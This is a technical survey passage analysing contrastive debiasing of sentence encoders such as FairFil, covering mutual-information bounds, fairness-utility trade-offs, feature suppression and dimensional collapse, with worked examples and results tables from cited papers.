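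| Embeddings and critic | Score with own swap | Score with the other swap | I_NCE in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender removed, either critic | equal | equal | 0 |
| Gender kept, learned critic | 3 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Gender kept, cosine similarity | 0.5 | 1 | −0.41 |

A learned critic can give high scores to pairs whose genders differ. FairFil's critic is a two-layer network, which can represent that rule, so keeping gender can raise I_NCE. A cosine critic instead gives its highest scores to embeddings that point the same way. The embedding of the boy sentence points the same way as that of the girl sentence's swap, which is the wrong candidate, so keeping gender lowers I_NCE. Training can then raise I_NCE by giving the boy and girl sentences the same embedding.

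Few batches contain such near-duplicates. The content is usually enough to tell 128 sentences apart, and a learned critic then gains almost nothing from gender, because I_NCE cannot exceed 7 bits for a batch of that size. The derivation therefore proves only that FairFil's objective allows the filter to keep gender and sometimes favours keeping it. Experiments are needed to show whether the trained filter does keep it.

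The SEAT results do not show whether the filter removes gender information from the embeddings. The contrastive term alone roughly halved the average effect size on pretrained BERT, so the filter changed how close gendered sentences lie to sentences about careers or mathematics. But an embedding could store gender in a direction at right angles to everything that separates career from family. A classifier could then read the gender without error even though the SEAT effect size was zero. Cheng and colleagues also plotted the embeddings in two dimensions and found that "he" and "she" lay at more balanced distances from various concepts after filtering, but the two words could still be easy to tell apart. Training a classifier to recover the original pronoun from the filtered embedding would test this more directly, but Cheng and colleagues report no such test.

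### Which features theory predicts will survive

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves a result for critics that reward similarity. It studies encoders that learn from pairs of altered images. It assumes that two hidden parts generate each image: content, which the alteration never changes, and style, which it may change. For instance, cropping or recolouring a photograph of a dog is supposed to leave the dog unchanged.

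In Von Kügelgen and colleagues' analysis, pulling the two versions of an image together penalises any feature that differs between them, and pushing different images apart discourages discarding content. They prove that an encoder optimised for both recovers the content up to an invertible mapping, so its embedding contains all of the content and none of the style.

In a counterfactual swap, "nurse" is content and "he" is style. The theory allows style to depend on content, as when sentences about nurses use "she" more often than "he". It therefore predicts that the embedding will lose the pronoun but keep the occupation and whatever the occupation implies about gender.

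The proof does not strictly apply to text, because it assumes continuous hidden variables and an alteration that draws a new style from a continuous range. A word swap only switches between two values. Von Kügelgen and colleagues still expect their results to hold more broadly.

A further assumption is that content may influence style but not the reverse. This is doubtful for text about people, since a person's gender may have affected which job they took. Replacing "he" with "she" yields a sentence about a woman in the same job, even though the same person might have had a different job as a woman.

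### Unchanged by the swap, or independent of gender

An encoder is swap-invariant if it always gives a sentence and its swap the same embedding. Its embeddings are independent of gender if I(Z; A) = 0, where Z is the embedding and A is gender. In that case, the embeddings of sentences about women have the same distribution as those of sentences about men, and no classifier can predict gender from them more accurately than by always guessing the more common one.

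An embedding can be swap-invariant and still contain information about gender. Suppose half the people in a collection of biographies are women, 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and everyone else is an engineer. An embedding that records only occupation is swap-invariant, because changing the pronouns does not change the job. Yet guessing "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every engineer is right 80% of the time. The embedding contains 1 − h(0.8) = 0.28 bits of information about gender, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability p.

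Independence does not guarantee swap invariance either. Suppose men and women each order tea half the time and coffee half the time, and an embedding has the value 1 for "he ordered tea" and "she ordered coffee" and 0 for the other two combinations. The value is independent of gender, but swapping "he" and "she" always changes it.

Whether an embedding is independent of gender also depends on the population. If a developer adds a gender-swapped copy of every biography to the collection, half of the nurses in the enlarged set are women, and the occupation embedding is independent of gender in that set. On the real biographies, the same embedding still contains 0.28 bits of information about gender. A test that only compares sentences with their swapped copies cannot detect this remaining information.

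### What independence costs

The occupation embedding can become independent of gender on the real biographies only by losing information about occupation. If Y is the occupation, then

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; Y, A) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; Y | A) ≤ I(Z; A) + H(Y | A)

The first step holds because an embedding cannot reveal less about occupation and gender together than about occupation alone. The equality is the chain rule for mutual information. The last step holds because the embedding cannot remove more uncertainty about occupation than there is once gender is known. If I(Z; A) = 0, this leaves

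I(Z; Y) ≤ H(Y | A)

In the example, nurses and engineers are equally common, so occupation has an entropy of 1 bit. Within each gender the split is 80 to 20, so the entropy of occupation given gender is H(Y | A) = h(0.8) = 0.72 bits. An encoding with no information about gender can therefore retain at most 0.72 bits about occupation.

The exact maximum in this example is lower, 0.40 bits. One embedding that reaches it has three values:

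- "nurse" for all the male nurses and a randomly chosen quarter of the female nurses;
- "engineer" for all the female engineers and a randomly chosen quarter of the male engineers;
- "unclear" for everyone else.

Each gender has 20% of its members under "nurse", 20% under "engineer" and 60% under "unclear", so the value reveals the occupation of 40% of the people but nothing about anyone's gender. The "unclear" women are all nurses and the "unclear" men are all engineers, so somebody who also knew each person's gender could work out every occupation. The bound of 0.72 bits includes this extra information, which is useless to anyone who doesn't know the gender.

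| Embedding | Bits about occupation | Bits about gender | Same after a swap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation and gender | 1 | 1 | no |
| Occupation only | 1 | 0.28 | yes |
| Three values as above | 0.40 | 0 | no |
| The same value for everyone | 0 | 0 | yes |

In this example, only an embedding that contains no information about occupation can have both properties. A swap-invariant embedding must encode male and female nurses alike. If it gives some value to a share p of nurses and a share q of engineers, that value goes to 0.8p + 0.2q of the women and 0.2p + 0.8q of the men. These two shares are equal only if p = q, so nurses and engineers are indistinguishable. The three-valued embedding keeps some information about occupation only because it encodes male and female nurses differently.

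Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, express the cost as prediction errors. They consider classifiers that satisfy demographic parity, meaning that they give the positive label to the same share of each group. For any such classifier, they prove that

error rate for women + error rate for men ≥ |P(Y = 1 | women) − P(Y = 1 | men)|

With "nurse" as the positive label, the right-hand side is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The bound holds because a classifier that labels the same share p of each group as nurses must mislabel at least |0.8 − p| of the women and |0.2 − p| of the men, and these add up to at least 0.6. As the groups are equally large, at least 30% of all predictions are wrong. A classifier using the occupation-only embedding could make no errors, but it would then label 80% of the women and 20% of the men as nurses.

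The three-valued embedding reaches the limit. If a classifier labels everyone under "nurse" and "unclear" as a nurse, it selects 80% of both groups, makes no errors on women and mislabels 60% of the men. Demographic parity can therefore coexist with very unequal error rates. But Zhao and Gordon also prove that if the best decision rules for the two groups are close, fair representations help bring the groups' error rates closer together.

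Developers can settle for a compromise. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, plot each representation by how much information it contains about the task and about the attribute. The ideal representation would contain all the information about the task and none about the attribute, but they point out that this is generally impossible when the two are related. They prove that the set of achievable points is convex, because an encoder can choose at random between two representations. In the biography example, an encoder that chose between the occupation-only and three-valued embeddings with equal probability would keep 0.70 bits of information about occupation and 0.14 bits about gender.

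Ideally, a debiasing method should be judged against such limits. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (2024) points out that earlier evaluations mainly compared models with one another, which does not show how much room for improvement remains. The limits are harder to establish for a task-agnostic text encoder because each later task has its own. An embedding fully independent of gender would have to lose information about any task whose labels are related to gender.

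### CLUB penalises the whole word

FairFil's contrastive term can at best produce swap invariance, while its CLUB term is meant to produce independence. But CLUB measures how much information the embedding contains about the sensitive word, and words such as "mother" carry meaning besides gender, so minimizing this term can also remove some of that other meaning.

A sensitive word can be split into the pair it belongs to, P, and its gender, A. "Mother" is the female member of the pair mother/father. By the chain rule,

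I(d; w) = I(d; P) + I(d; A | P)

Only the right-hand term concerns gender. Suppose "mother", "father", "daughter" and "son" are equally common. An embedding that keeps only the generation (parent or child) has 1 bit of mutual information with the word, and so does one that keeps only the gender. A penalty on mutual information is therefore equally high for both. In "My mother drove me to school", this penalty discourages the embedding from recording that a parent did the driving.

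The contrastive term instead favors keeping kinship information. The swapped sentence, "My father drove me to school", is also about a parent, which helps the critic tell it apart from a sentence about a daughter. How much kinship information survives therefore depends partly on the weight β. If all twenty words on FairFil's gender list were equally common, identifying the word would take 4.32 bits, of which gender accounts for only one. In real text, gender accounts for a larger share, because pronouns are far more common than words such as "daughter".

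The obvious remedy is to replace the word's vector with a gender label, so that only gender information raises the penalty. Hemamou and Coleman (2022), in *Delivering Fairness in Human Resources AI*, had no such label because they wanted to remove gender and ethnicity from representations of CVs and short biographies without collecting either attribute. They instead minimised the mutual information between these representations and the embedding of the person's name. They warn that CLUB can work poorly if many dimensions of the target vector are irrelevant, so they first train and freeze a small network that compresses the name to the features it shares with the person's text.

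When Hemamou and Coleman plotted the compressed names, the genders were easier to tell apart than in the original embeddings. On 24,000 synthetic CVs, the compressed versions of InfoNCE and another estimator, KNIFE, worked best for gender and ethnicity, ahead of CLUB. The method also doesn't limit removal to the intended attributes. They suggest that names in real biographies may also reflect class, religion or age.

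### Drawing negatives from the same group

*Conditional Contrastive Learning for Improving Fairness in Self-Supervised Learning* (Ma, Tsai and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that gender can help a critic only if the candidates in a batch differ in gender. In ordinary contrastive training on photographs of faces, the positive pair is two altered copies of one photograph, so both show the same gender. The negatives are random photographs, many of which show the other gender, so an encoder can rule out many of them by recording gender. Gender also helps in FairFil, where the positive has the opposite gender, because in both cases gender is related within positive pairs and unrelated within random ones.

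Ma and colleagues first pick a group and then draw all the positive and negative pairs from it. In the notation used for FairFil, their objective is

CCL = E_a [ I_NCE(d; d′ | A = a) ]

Each I_NCE uses pairs from a single group a, and E_a averages over groups. The critic g passes the two embeddings through a small network, takes their cosine similarity and divides it by a constant called the temperature. Training maximises CCL, which Ma and colleagues prove is a lower bound on I(D; D′ | A), the information that the two embeddings share once the attribute is known.

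The same idea would apply to FairFil. If all the original sentences in a batch were about men, all the swaps would be about women, so encoding gender would not help the critic choose among the swaps, and the extra bit would disappear.

However, an objective that gives no reward for encoding gender does not necessarily remove it. If the gender swap is reversible, an embedding that keeps the whole sentence and one that drops only the gender both reach I(D; D′ | A) = H(C | A), so the objective does not penalise keeping gender. It also favours keeping features related to gender, since "nurse" still distinguishes one woman's biography from another's. Ma and colleagues argue that conditioning excludes the attribute's information, but it excludes only the attribute's contribution to the score, and the embedding may still contain the attribute.

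The method needs an attribute label for every training example, but no task labels. For text, a word list could label sentences with gendered words but not "The nurse was tired". Ma and colleagues list unknown or partly known attributes as a limitation. Handling several attributes at once means conditioning on their combinations, which makes the groups smaller. In a workshop version of the paper, Ma and colleagues add that the method guarantees nothing about attributes it does not condition on. *Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel* (Tsai, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the same-group sampling with a kernel method that estimates the comparisons from the similarity between examples. Tsai, Li and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, including on fair contrastive learning.

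Ma and colleagues tested their objective on five tabular datasets and two collections of face images, but not on text. They trained an encoder without task labels, froze it and trained a small network on its output for each task. The table compares ordinary contrastive training with the conditional version. The parity gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions. The odds gap is the sum of the differences in their true-positive and false-positive rates.

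| Dataset and attribute | Accuracy (%) | Parity gap | Odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 83.1 → 85.4 | 0.210 → 0.110 | 0.410 → 0.070 |
| COMPAS, race | 71.2 → 71.0 | 0.103 → 0.080 | 0.227 → 0.132 |
| Crime, race | 82.1 → 82.6 | 0.502 → 0.211 | 0.530 → 0.224 |
| German credit, age | 72.5 → 74.3 | 0.250 → 0.083 | 0.382 → 0.128 |
| Law School, race | 83.6 → 84.8 | 0.086 → 0.051 | 0.212 → 0.153 |
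| CelebA "attractive", gender | 81.7 → 82.1 | 0.277 → 0.202 | 0.212 → 0.101 |
| CelebA "wavy hair", gender | 67.7 → 67.7 | 0.403 → 0.202 | 0.355 → 0.189 |
| CelebA "smiling", gender | 89.3 → 89.7 | 0.102 → 0.086 | 0.142 → 0.060 |
| UTKFace, race | 78.0 → 78.5 | 0.335 → 0.191 | 0.421 → 0.156 |

Both gaps shrink in every row, and accuracy falls only on COMPAS, by 0.2 points. Since the main change is where the pairs come from, the results support the explanation that mixed-group negatives make an encoder more likely to record the attribute. A separate comparison also supports this explanation. An image model with contrastive pretraining was about as accurate as one trained directly on the labels (80.1% versus 80.4%), but its odds gap was much larger (0.541 versus 0.186).

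The remaining parity gaps, between 0.05 and 0.21, show that the embeddings are not independent of the attribute. The conditional method is also not always the fairest. On Adult, the adversarial method LAFTR had a smaller odds gap, 0.030, though its accuracy was lower, at 84.0%. The tables give no measure of spread and contain at least one error. The 2021 version lists the gap in true-positive rates on Adult as 0.090, while the workshop version lists it as 0.040. The 0.090 figure cannot be right if the odds gap that includes it is 0.070.

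### Adding a penalty on everything else

Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, also draw negatives from the same group, but they add a term that can actually remove the attribute. They start from the identity

I(Z; A) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | A)

The identity I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A) holds because the encoder computes the embedding Z from the input X, possibly with random noise, so the attribute A gives no further information about Z once X is known. I(Z; X) is all the information the embedding contains about the input, I(Z; A) is the information it contains about the attribute, and I(Z; X | A) is the part that can still distinguish members of the same group.

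A contrastive term with same-group negatives raises I(Z; X | A), much as in Ma and colleagues' method. A compression term lowers I(Z; X) by keeping the distribution of each embedding close to a standard normal distribution. If the embedding records gender, it pays for this in the compression term and gains nothing in the contrastive one. The full objective, with weights β and λ, is to maximise

I(Y; Z | A) − β [ I(Z; X) − λ I(Z; X | A) ]

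The term I(Y; Z | A) preserves information about the task, so the method needs task labels as well as attribute labels and is not task-agnostic. Gupta and colleagues replace I(Z; X) with an upper bound and I(Z; X | A) with a lower bound. With λ = 1, the bracket is therefore an upper bound on I(Z; A) regardless of how well the networks have learned, whereas CLUB with a learned q does not guarantee a bound. They found that λ = 2 worked better and used it in most experiments. With that setting the bracket no longer bounds I(Z; A), although a developer could still compute the λ = 1 version after training.

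An upper bound on I(Z; A) is useful because, by another theorem in the same paper, low mutual information with the attribute limits the parity gap of every classifier that uses only the embedding. However, the mutual information must be very low to keep the gap small. With two equally large groups, selecting 55% of one and 45% of the other, a gap of 10 points, requires only 0.007 bits about group membership. The 0.28 bits in the occupation-only embedding are enough for a gap of 60 points.

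Gupta and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, neither of which contains running text. They predicted income from census data, with gender as the attribute, and a health index from patient records, with age as the attribute. They summarised the trade-off between accuracy and parity in one number, with a maximum of 1. Their method scored 0.307 on the census data and 0.319 on the patient records, while the best scores among the other methods were 0.251 and 0.202.

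Their experiments also exposed a weakness in a common test of debiasing, which is to train a classifier to predict the attribute from the embedding and treat failure as evidence of removal. Some embeddings from adversarial methods passed this test, but a similar or simpler model could easily predict the attribute after the researchers rescaled each coordinate to the same mean and spread, a routine step before training a classifier. Some of these embeddings also led to larger parity gaps than a network trained without a fairness constraint. Likewise, failing to recover the pronoun from FairFil's output would not prove that gender is gone, although recovering it would prove that gender remains.

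## How debiasing loses linguistic information

The MABEL paper, by He and colleagues, tested FairFil's word prediction and found that BERT could no longer distinguish sensible words from unrelated ones after its vectors passed through the fair filter. The filter may destroy information about the sentence, or it may rearrange the vectors so that BERT's original language-modelling head can no longer use them.

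### A near-perfect stereotype score from a broken model

Cheng and colleagues had released no code for FairFil, so He and colleagues wrote their own version, without the CLUB term, and averaged its results over three runs.

| Model | StereoSet LM | StereoSet SS | ICAT | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.17 | 60.28 | 66.86 | 57.25 |
| FairFil, re-implemented | 44.85 | 50.93 | 44.01 | 49.03 |
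| Model that picks at random | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Both of FairFil's stereotype scores are within a point of the ideal 50. He et al. warn against taking this as evidence of fairness, because a model that picks at random would also score about 50. The spread of FairFil's CrowS-Pairs scores is consistent with random picking. Picking at random on each of the 262 gender pairs would give a standard deviation of 50/√262, or 3.1 percentage points. FairFil's standard deviation between runs was 3.4 points, while MABEL's was 0.8.

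The LM score is even below chance. FairFil ranked the unrelated word higher in 55% of comparisons, and the standard deviation between runs, 1.5 points, is too small to explain the gap. The head may receive nearly the same vector for every sentence. It would then rank the vocabulary in the same order every time, and the LM score would depend on where StereoSet's unrelated words fall in that order. Individual predictions could confirm or rule this out, but He and colleagues do not report them.

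The collapse might also be a fault of the re-implementation. Its average SEAT effect size of 0.188 is close to the 0.179 that Cheng and colleagues published for FairFil without the CLUB term, but the effect sizes on individual tests differ by an average of 0.105. On the test that pairs names with science and the arts, for example, the re-implementation scores 0.530 and the original 0.320. The results also vary a lot between runs. The test that pairs names with career or family has a mean of 0.279 and a standard deviation of 0.147.

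Task scores are a better check than SEAT, which does not measure language ability. After fine-tuning, the re-implementation scores 92.4 on SST-2, 55.5 on CoLA and 91.3 on QNLI, while Cheng and colleagues reported 91.7, 56.5 and 91.0. The two versions therefore seem to preserve similar amounts of information, at least when BERT is fine-tuned. How the CLUB term affects word prediction remains unknown.

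### Head mismatch

Pretraining fits the language-modelling head to BERT's own vectors, so changing how those vectors encode information can ruin the head's predictions even if no information is lost. Suppose the vectors have two entries and the vocabulary has two words. The head gives "tired" the weights (1, 0) and "fish" the weights (0, 1), and a word's score is the dot product of its weights with the vector. For the gap in "The nurse was ___", the encoder returns (2, 0). "Tired" therefore scores 2 and "fish" scores 0, which gives "tired" a softmax probability of 88%.

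A filter that swaps the two entries turns the vector (2, 0) into (0, 2), and the old head's probability for "tired" drops to 12%. But swapping the entries back recovers every vector exactly, and a new head with the two sets of weights exchanged would predict as well as the old one. The swap also preserves the cosine similarities between vectors, so SEAT scores and a contrastive loss with a cosine critic would stay the same.

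FairFil's training does not penalize the filter for changing the layout that the head relies on, because the critic learns alongside the filter and can adapt to a new layout. ReLU also replaces every negative entry with zero, although BERT's vectors contain both positive and negative entries. Finally, Cheng and colleagues trained the filter on vectors for whole sentences, whereas StereoSet requires the vector at the position of the missing word.

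He and colleagues attribute FairFil's low LM score to its filter not being trained with a language-modelling head. Their own method, MABEL, provides good evidence that a mismatch between encoder and head can lower the score. When they trained MABEL without masked language modelling, its LM score was only 55.8, but it averaged 84.56 on SentEval, which trains new classifiers on the frozen vectors, compared with 83.73 for BERT. An encoder can therefore predict words poorly with the old head and still produce vectors at least as useful as BERT's for classifying sentences.

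FairFil's GLUE scores also suggest that head mismatch explains much of its collapse. GLUE replaces the language-modelling head with a new classifier, and the re-implementation of FairFil then averages 80.9, compared with 81.8 for BERT. It scores slightly higher than BERT on three of the eight tasks. Nearly two-thirds of the total shortfall comes from MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, where accuracy falls from 85.3% to 80.6%. The next largest drop is on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy falls from 65.0% to 63.2%.

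If the filter does some damage and fine-tuning repairs it, the repair should be least complete on MRPC and RTE, which have the smallest training sets of the eight GLUE tasks. The small average difference on GLUE may partly reflect this repair, so it doesn't show that the filter preserves nearly everything.

### What the frozen vectors still contain

SentEval prevents this repair by keeping both BERT and the filter fixed.

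| SentEval task | BERT | FairFil, re-implemented | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (MR) | 80.99 | 76.94 | −4.05 |
| Product reviews (CR) | 85.67 | 80.34 | −5.33 |
| Subjective or objective (SUBJ) | 95.31 | 92.82 | −2.49 |
| Opinion phrases (MPQA) | 87.40 | 83.54 | −3.86 |
| Film sentiment (SST-2) | 86.99 | 81.88 | −5.11 |
| Question type (TREC) | 84.20 | 79.20 | −5.00 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 65.57 | 69.28 | +3.71 |
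| Average | 83.73 | 80.57 | −3.16 |

The average understates the damage because it includes the gain on MRPC. On the other six tasks, FairFil loses 4.3 points on average, so the classifiers make about a third more errors. The gain on MRPC is weak evidence of better representations, because Sent-Debias scores even higher on that task, at 70.14, but lower than both BERT and FairFil on all the others.

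A second test with frozen encoders gives a similar result. He et al. trained a linear classifier to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from their online biography. With frozen vectors, accuracy was 79.63% for BERT and 74.69% for FairFil. With fine-tuning, it was 84.14% and 83.18%. Fine-tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.0, which is consistent with it restoring features that the filter had removed or made hard to extract.

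In a third test, on inference between sentences, He and colleagues trained a linear classifier on frozen vectors to label one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. They applied it to pairs such as "The woman ate a bagel" and "The nurse ate a bagel", for which "neither" is always correct. With FairFil's vectors, the classifier chose "neither" for 32% of pairs, about as often as random guessing would. BERT's figure, from an earlier paper, is 51%. This result is harder to interpret than the other two, because the classifier can fail either because the vectors encode a stereotype that nurses are women or because they capture the sentences' meaning poorly.

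StereoSet's LM score and SentEval can rank encoders in opposite orders. Meade and colleagues measured an LM score of 84.20 for Sent-Debias, so it predicts words as well as BERT does. But He and colleagues found that it averages only 74.33 on SentEval, six points below FairFil. Sent-Debias removes a few directions from the embeddings and leaves the others unchanged, which makes its output easier for the original word-prediction head to use. The LM score therefore shows whether an encoder still works with its original head, but is a poor guide to how much information the encoder retains.

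FairFil thus loses much less usable information than the StereoSet result suggests, but the loss is not negligible. The frozen tests don't measure it exactly, because a linear classifier can miss information that is still present. They also don't show that the contrastive loss is responsible. If half of the 768 entries are negative before ReLU, the filter sets 384 of them to zero, and it would do so even without training. He and colleagues do not report SentEval scores for an untrained filter, which would separate the effect of the layer from that of the contrastive loss.

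### Feature suppression

The contrastive loss itself may also do harm, because it rewards the filter only for features that help the critic pick the right sentence out of a batch. Once a few features are enough for this, the filter can drop the others with almost no increase in the loss, which researchers call feature suppression.

Suppose every sentence has one of 1,000 equally common topics, and half the sentences are negated, whatever the topic. An embedding that records only the topic can't distinguish "She caught the train" from "She did not catch the train". But in a batch of 128, there is an 88% chance that no other sentence shares the anchor's topic, so the critic can find the anchor's swap by topic alone.

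The table compares the mutual information between two such embeddings with the highest value that I_NCE can reach for a batch of 128, averaged over many batches. The features are independent of each other, and the swap changes none of them.

| What the embedding records | Mutual information (bits) | Highest I_NCE (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 topics | 3.32 | 3.27 |
| 10 topics and negation | 4.32 | 4.21 |
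| 1,000 topics | 9.97 | 6.88 |
| 1,000 topics and negation | 10.97 | 6.94 |
| 1,000 topics, negation and tense | 11.97 | 6.97 |

Negation adds one bit of mutual information however many topics there are. With 10 topics, encoding negation raises I_NCE by 0.94 bits, so the training objective strongly rewards it. With 1,000 topics, the gain is only 0.06 bits, because I_NCE is already close to its limit of log₂ 128, or 7 bits. Encoding tense as well adds another 0.03 bits. Word order also adds little to I_NCE, because few batches contain two sentences that differ only in word order, such as "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog". FairFil's swap also leaves every unlisted word in place, so the critic can usually identify the match from shared vocabulary.

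Larger batches are an inefficient remedy because each additional bit requires doubling the batch size. Raising the limit from 7 to 20 bits would require batches of 1,048,576 sentences, more than five times as many as Cheng and colleagues had in total.

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proves that the contrastive loss sometimes rewards neither keeping a feature nor discarding it. The proof uses unit-length embeddings and an unlimited number of negatives, so the result does not depend on log N. It assumes that the features are independent and that each varies evenly over a sphere with as many dimensions as the embedding. One feature is then enough to spread the embeddings evenly, which minimizes the loss. For any given feature, some encoders that keep it reach this minimum, and so do some that discard it.

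Robinson and colleagues also found that a lower loss can accompany worse representations. They trained 33 encoders on images that each combined one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures. Encoders with a lower loss made fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Harder negatives, which resemble the anchor more closely, reduced errors on shape and texture but increased them on colour.

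*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) examines which of the equally good solutions training is likely to find. The researchers analysed a linear encoder trained with a close relative of InfoNCE. If the embedding has too few dimensions for all the features, the solution with the smallest weights keeps the features that vary most between examples and drops the rest. Other solutions with the same loss keep a feature that this one drops. In their simulations, gradient descent behaved as the theory predicts for the smallest-weight solution, but they did not prove that it always does.

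For text, this would disadvantage rare features. If half of all sentences are in the past tense, a yes-or-no feature for tense has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one sentence in twenty is negated, the variance of negation is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. When the representation can't hold both, a loss that favours high-variance features would drop negation before tense, even though negation reverses the meaning of a sentence.

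Xue and colleagues found that wider networks reduced this kind of suppression. They added irrelevant random bits to small photographs and trained image networks of different widths on them. Classification accuracy rose from 86.7% for the narrowest network to 97.7% for the widest on one dataset, and from 23.5% to 57.4% on another. FairFil's 768 entries may therefore reduce suppression somewhat.

Xue and colleagues also prove that extra dimensions don't help if the altered copies preserve irrelevant features better than useful ones and the irrelevant features are varied enough to identify each example. FairFil's swaps may partly meet these conditions. A swap leaves surnames, numbers and rare words unchanged, and these identify a sentence well. It can also break the grammar, since the literal swap turns "I saw her" into "I saw his". The loss might then be lower for an embedding that records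 the rare words and ignores whether the sentence is grammatical. This is a conjecture, because the theorem covers only linear encoders.

Suppression can be severe. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) trained a network with a contrastive loss on images of two handwritten digits, then tested how well a classifier could recognise each digit from the embeddings. When both digits were 20 pixels wide, accuracy on the first was 98.7%. When the first digit was still 20 pixels wide but the second was 80, accuracy on the first dropped to 20.3%, not far above the 16.5% for an untrained network. A network trained on labels recognised both digits about 99% of the time throughout.

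Chen and colleagues also added random bits to images, keeping the same bits in both copies of each image. A few bits were enough to stop contrastive training from learning the images' content, but they hardly affected a variational autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. Reconstruction requires every visible feature, even those that do not distinguish one example from another. Masked language modelling has a similar advantage, which is one reason to add it to a debiasing loss.

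Unlike the networks in these experiments, BERT has already learned its features before debiasing starts, but contrastive training can also remove features that a network has learned. Xue and colleagues trained a network with a supervised contrastive loss, whose positive pairs are images of the same broad class. They found that the network learned finer distinctions within each class for about 200 epochs and then began to lose them. FairFil keeps BERT frozen, but its filter still has to learn to pass BERT's features on if it starts from random weights, as is usual.

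### Dimensional collapse and effective rank

Besides losing particular distinctions through feature suppression, embeddings can undergo dimensional collapse, in which the vectors have many entries but vary in only a few directions. Negatives prevent all the vectors from becoming identical, but they don't ensure that a contrastive loss uses all the available directions. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*. They trained SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, on photographs and found that its 128-dimensional embeddings had almost no variation in a number of directions.

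They identify two mechanisms. The first can occur even in a linear encoder with a single weight matrix W and a critic based on distance. During training, W changes at the rate

dW/dt = W (Σ₀ − Σ₁)

Σ₀ measures how much examples differ from one another in each direction, and Σ₁ measures how much an example differs from its altered copy. In any direction where Σ₁ is larger than Σ₀, the weights shrink towards zero.

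When the method uses gender swaps, this mechanism reduces gender information, as intended. Suppose BERT encodes gender in one direction, as +1 or −1. A swap always changes the value by 2, so the squared difference is 4. If both genders are equally common, two random sentences differ in gender half the time, so their average squared difference is 2. Since 2 − 4 is negative, training shrinks the gender direction. Directions that the swap doesn't change have a Σ₁ of zero, so this mechanism doesn't shrink them. But if a swap also makes a sentence ungrammatical, it may change directions that encode grammar, and training could shrink those too. FairFil's learned critic makes both predictions less certain, because it can reward embeddings that differ in gender.

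The second mechanism requires at least two layers and can occur even if the altered copies differ little. Jing and colleagues show that in a two-layer linear network, the strength of each direction grows at a rate that depends on its current strength in both layers. If the strengths in the two layers are equal, the rate is proportional to their cube. In that case, a direction that starts at 0.1 initially grows a thousand times more slowly than one that starts at 1, and may still be negligible when training ends.

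It is unclear how far this applies to FairFil. The filter has one layer, but the critic adds two more during training. Jing and colleagues also found that SimCLR's embeddings collapsed less when an extra network, discarded after training, separated them from the loss. FairFil's critic also sits between the filter's output and the loss, so it may protect that output from collapse.

The 2025 paper *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* proposes a further cause. In its simulations, a very large learning rate can push embeddings too far apart in one step, after which they settle on a single line. The InfoNCE gradient is then zero, so training does not spread them out again.

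A common measure of dimensional collapse is the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry a substantial share of the variance. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, calculate it as

erank = exp( −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the share of the variance in direction i. The sum is the entropy of these shares. The table gives four examples with four directions each.

| Shares of the variance | Directions with any variance | Effective rank |
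|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4 | 4.00 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 4 | 2.56 |
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 2 | 2.00 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 4 | 1.18 |

In the bottom row, the ordinary rank is four, although nearly all the variation lies along one dimension. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) calls this "soft collapse". The effective rank ranges from 1 to the number of dimensions or examples, whichever is smaller (*IConE*, 2026).

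Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *Drive vs. Decay* and *IConE* calculate the shares from the singular values of the embedding matrix, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Under that definition, the embeddings in the bottom row have an effective rank of 2.23 instead of 1.18.

The effective rank also does not measure what the directions encode. Random noise can have the highest possible effective rank. If negation accounts for 1% of the variance, an embedding can lose it with almost no change in effective rank. A falling effective rank can therefore reveal a general collapse, but a stable one does not mean that the embedding has kept its grammatical information.

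### Recent evidence from text

The experiments described so far used images or simulations, but more recent work has found collapse in text models too. Dinh and Vo trained an encoder the size of BERT-large on 100,000 sentences. Its task was to predict the vectors of hidden words from the surrounding text, without a language-modelling head. During training, its effective rank fell and its embeddings became more alike. It also performed poorly on other tasks. The same pattern appeared in five runs with different samples of sentences.

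Dinh and Vo attribute the collapse to the ambiguity of language. "The nurse was ___" could continue with "tired", "late" or "kind". A model trained to predict a single vector with the smallest squared error will predict the average of the plausible words' vectors, and the encoder can reduce the error further by making those vectors alike. Masked language modelling avoids this pressure because it assigns each word its own probability. A contrastive loss has negatives to counteract the pressure. The result therefore does not carry over directly to FairFil, but it shows that a text encoder can collapse when its training operates only on vectors.

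*Learning to Compress* (2025) reports a milder case in large language models trained to condense long texts into a few vectors. It compares two training objectives on 60,000 texts from a collection of scientific documents. One uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to match probability distributions over words, while the other only raises the probability of the words that occur. The latter led to more severe dimensional collapse. The paper suggests this is because matching distributions preserves more information about infrequent words.

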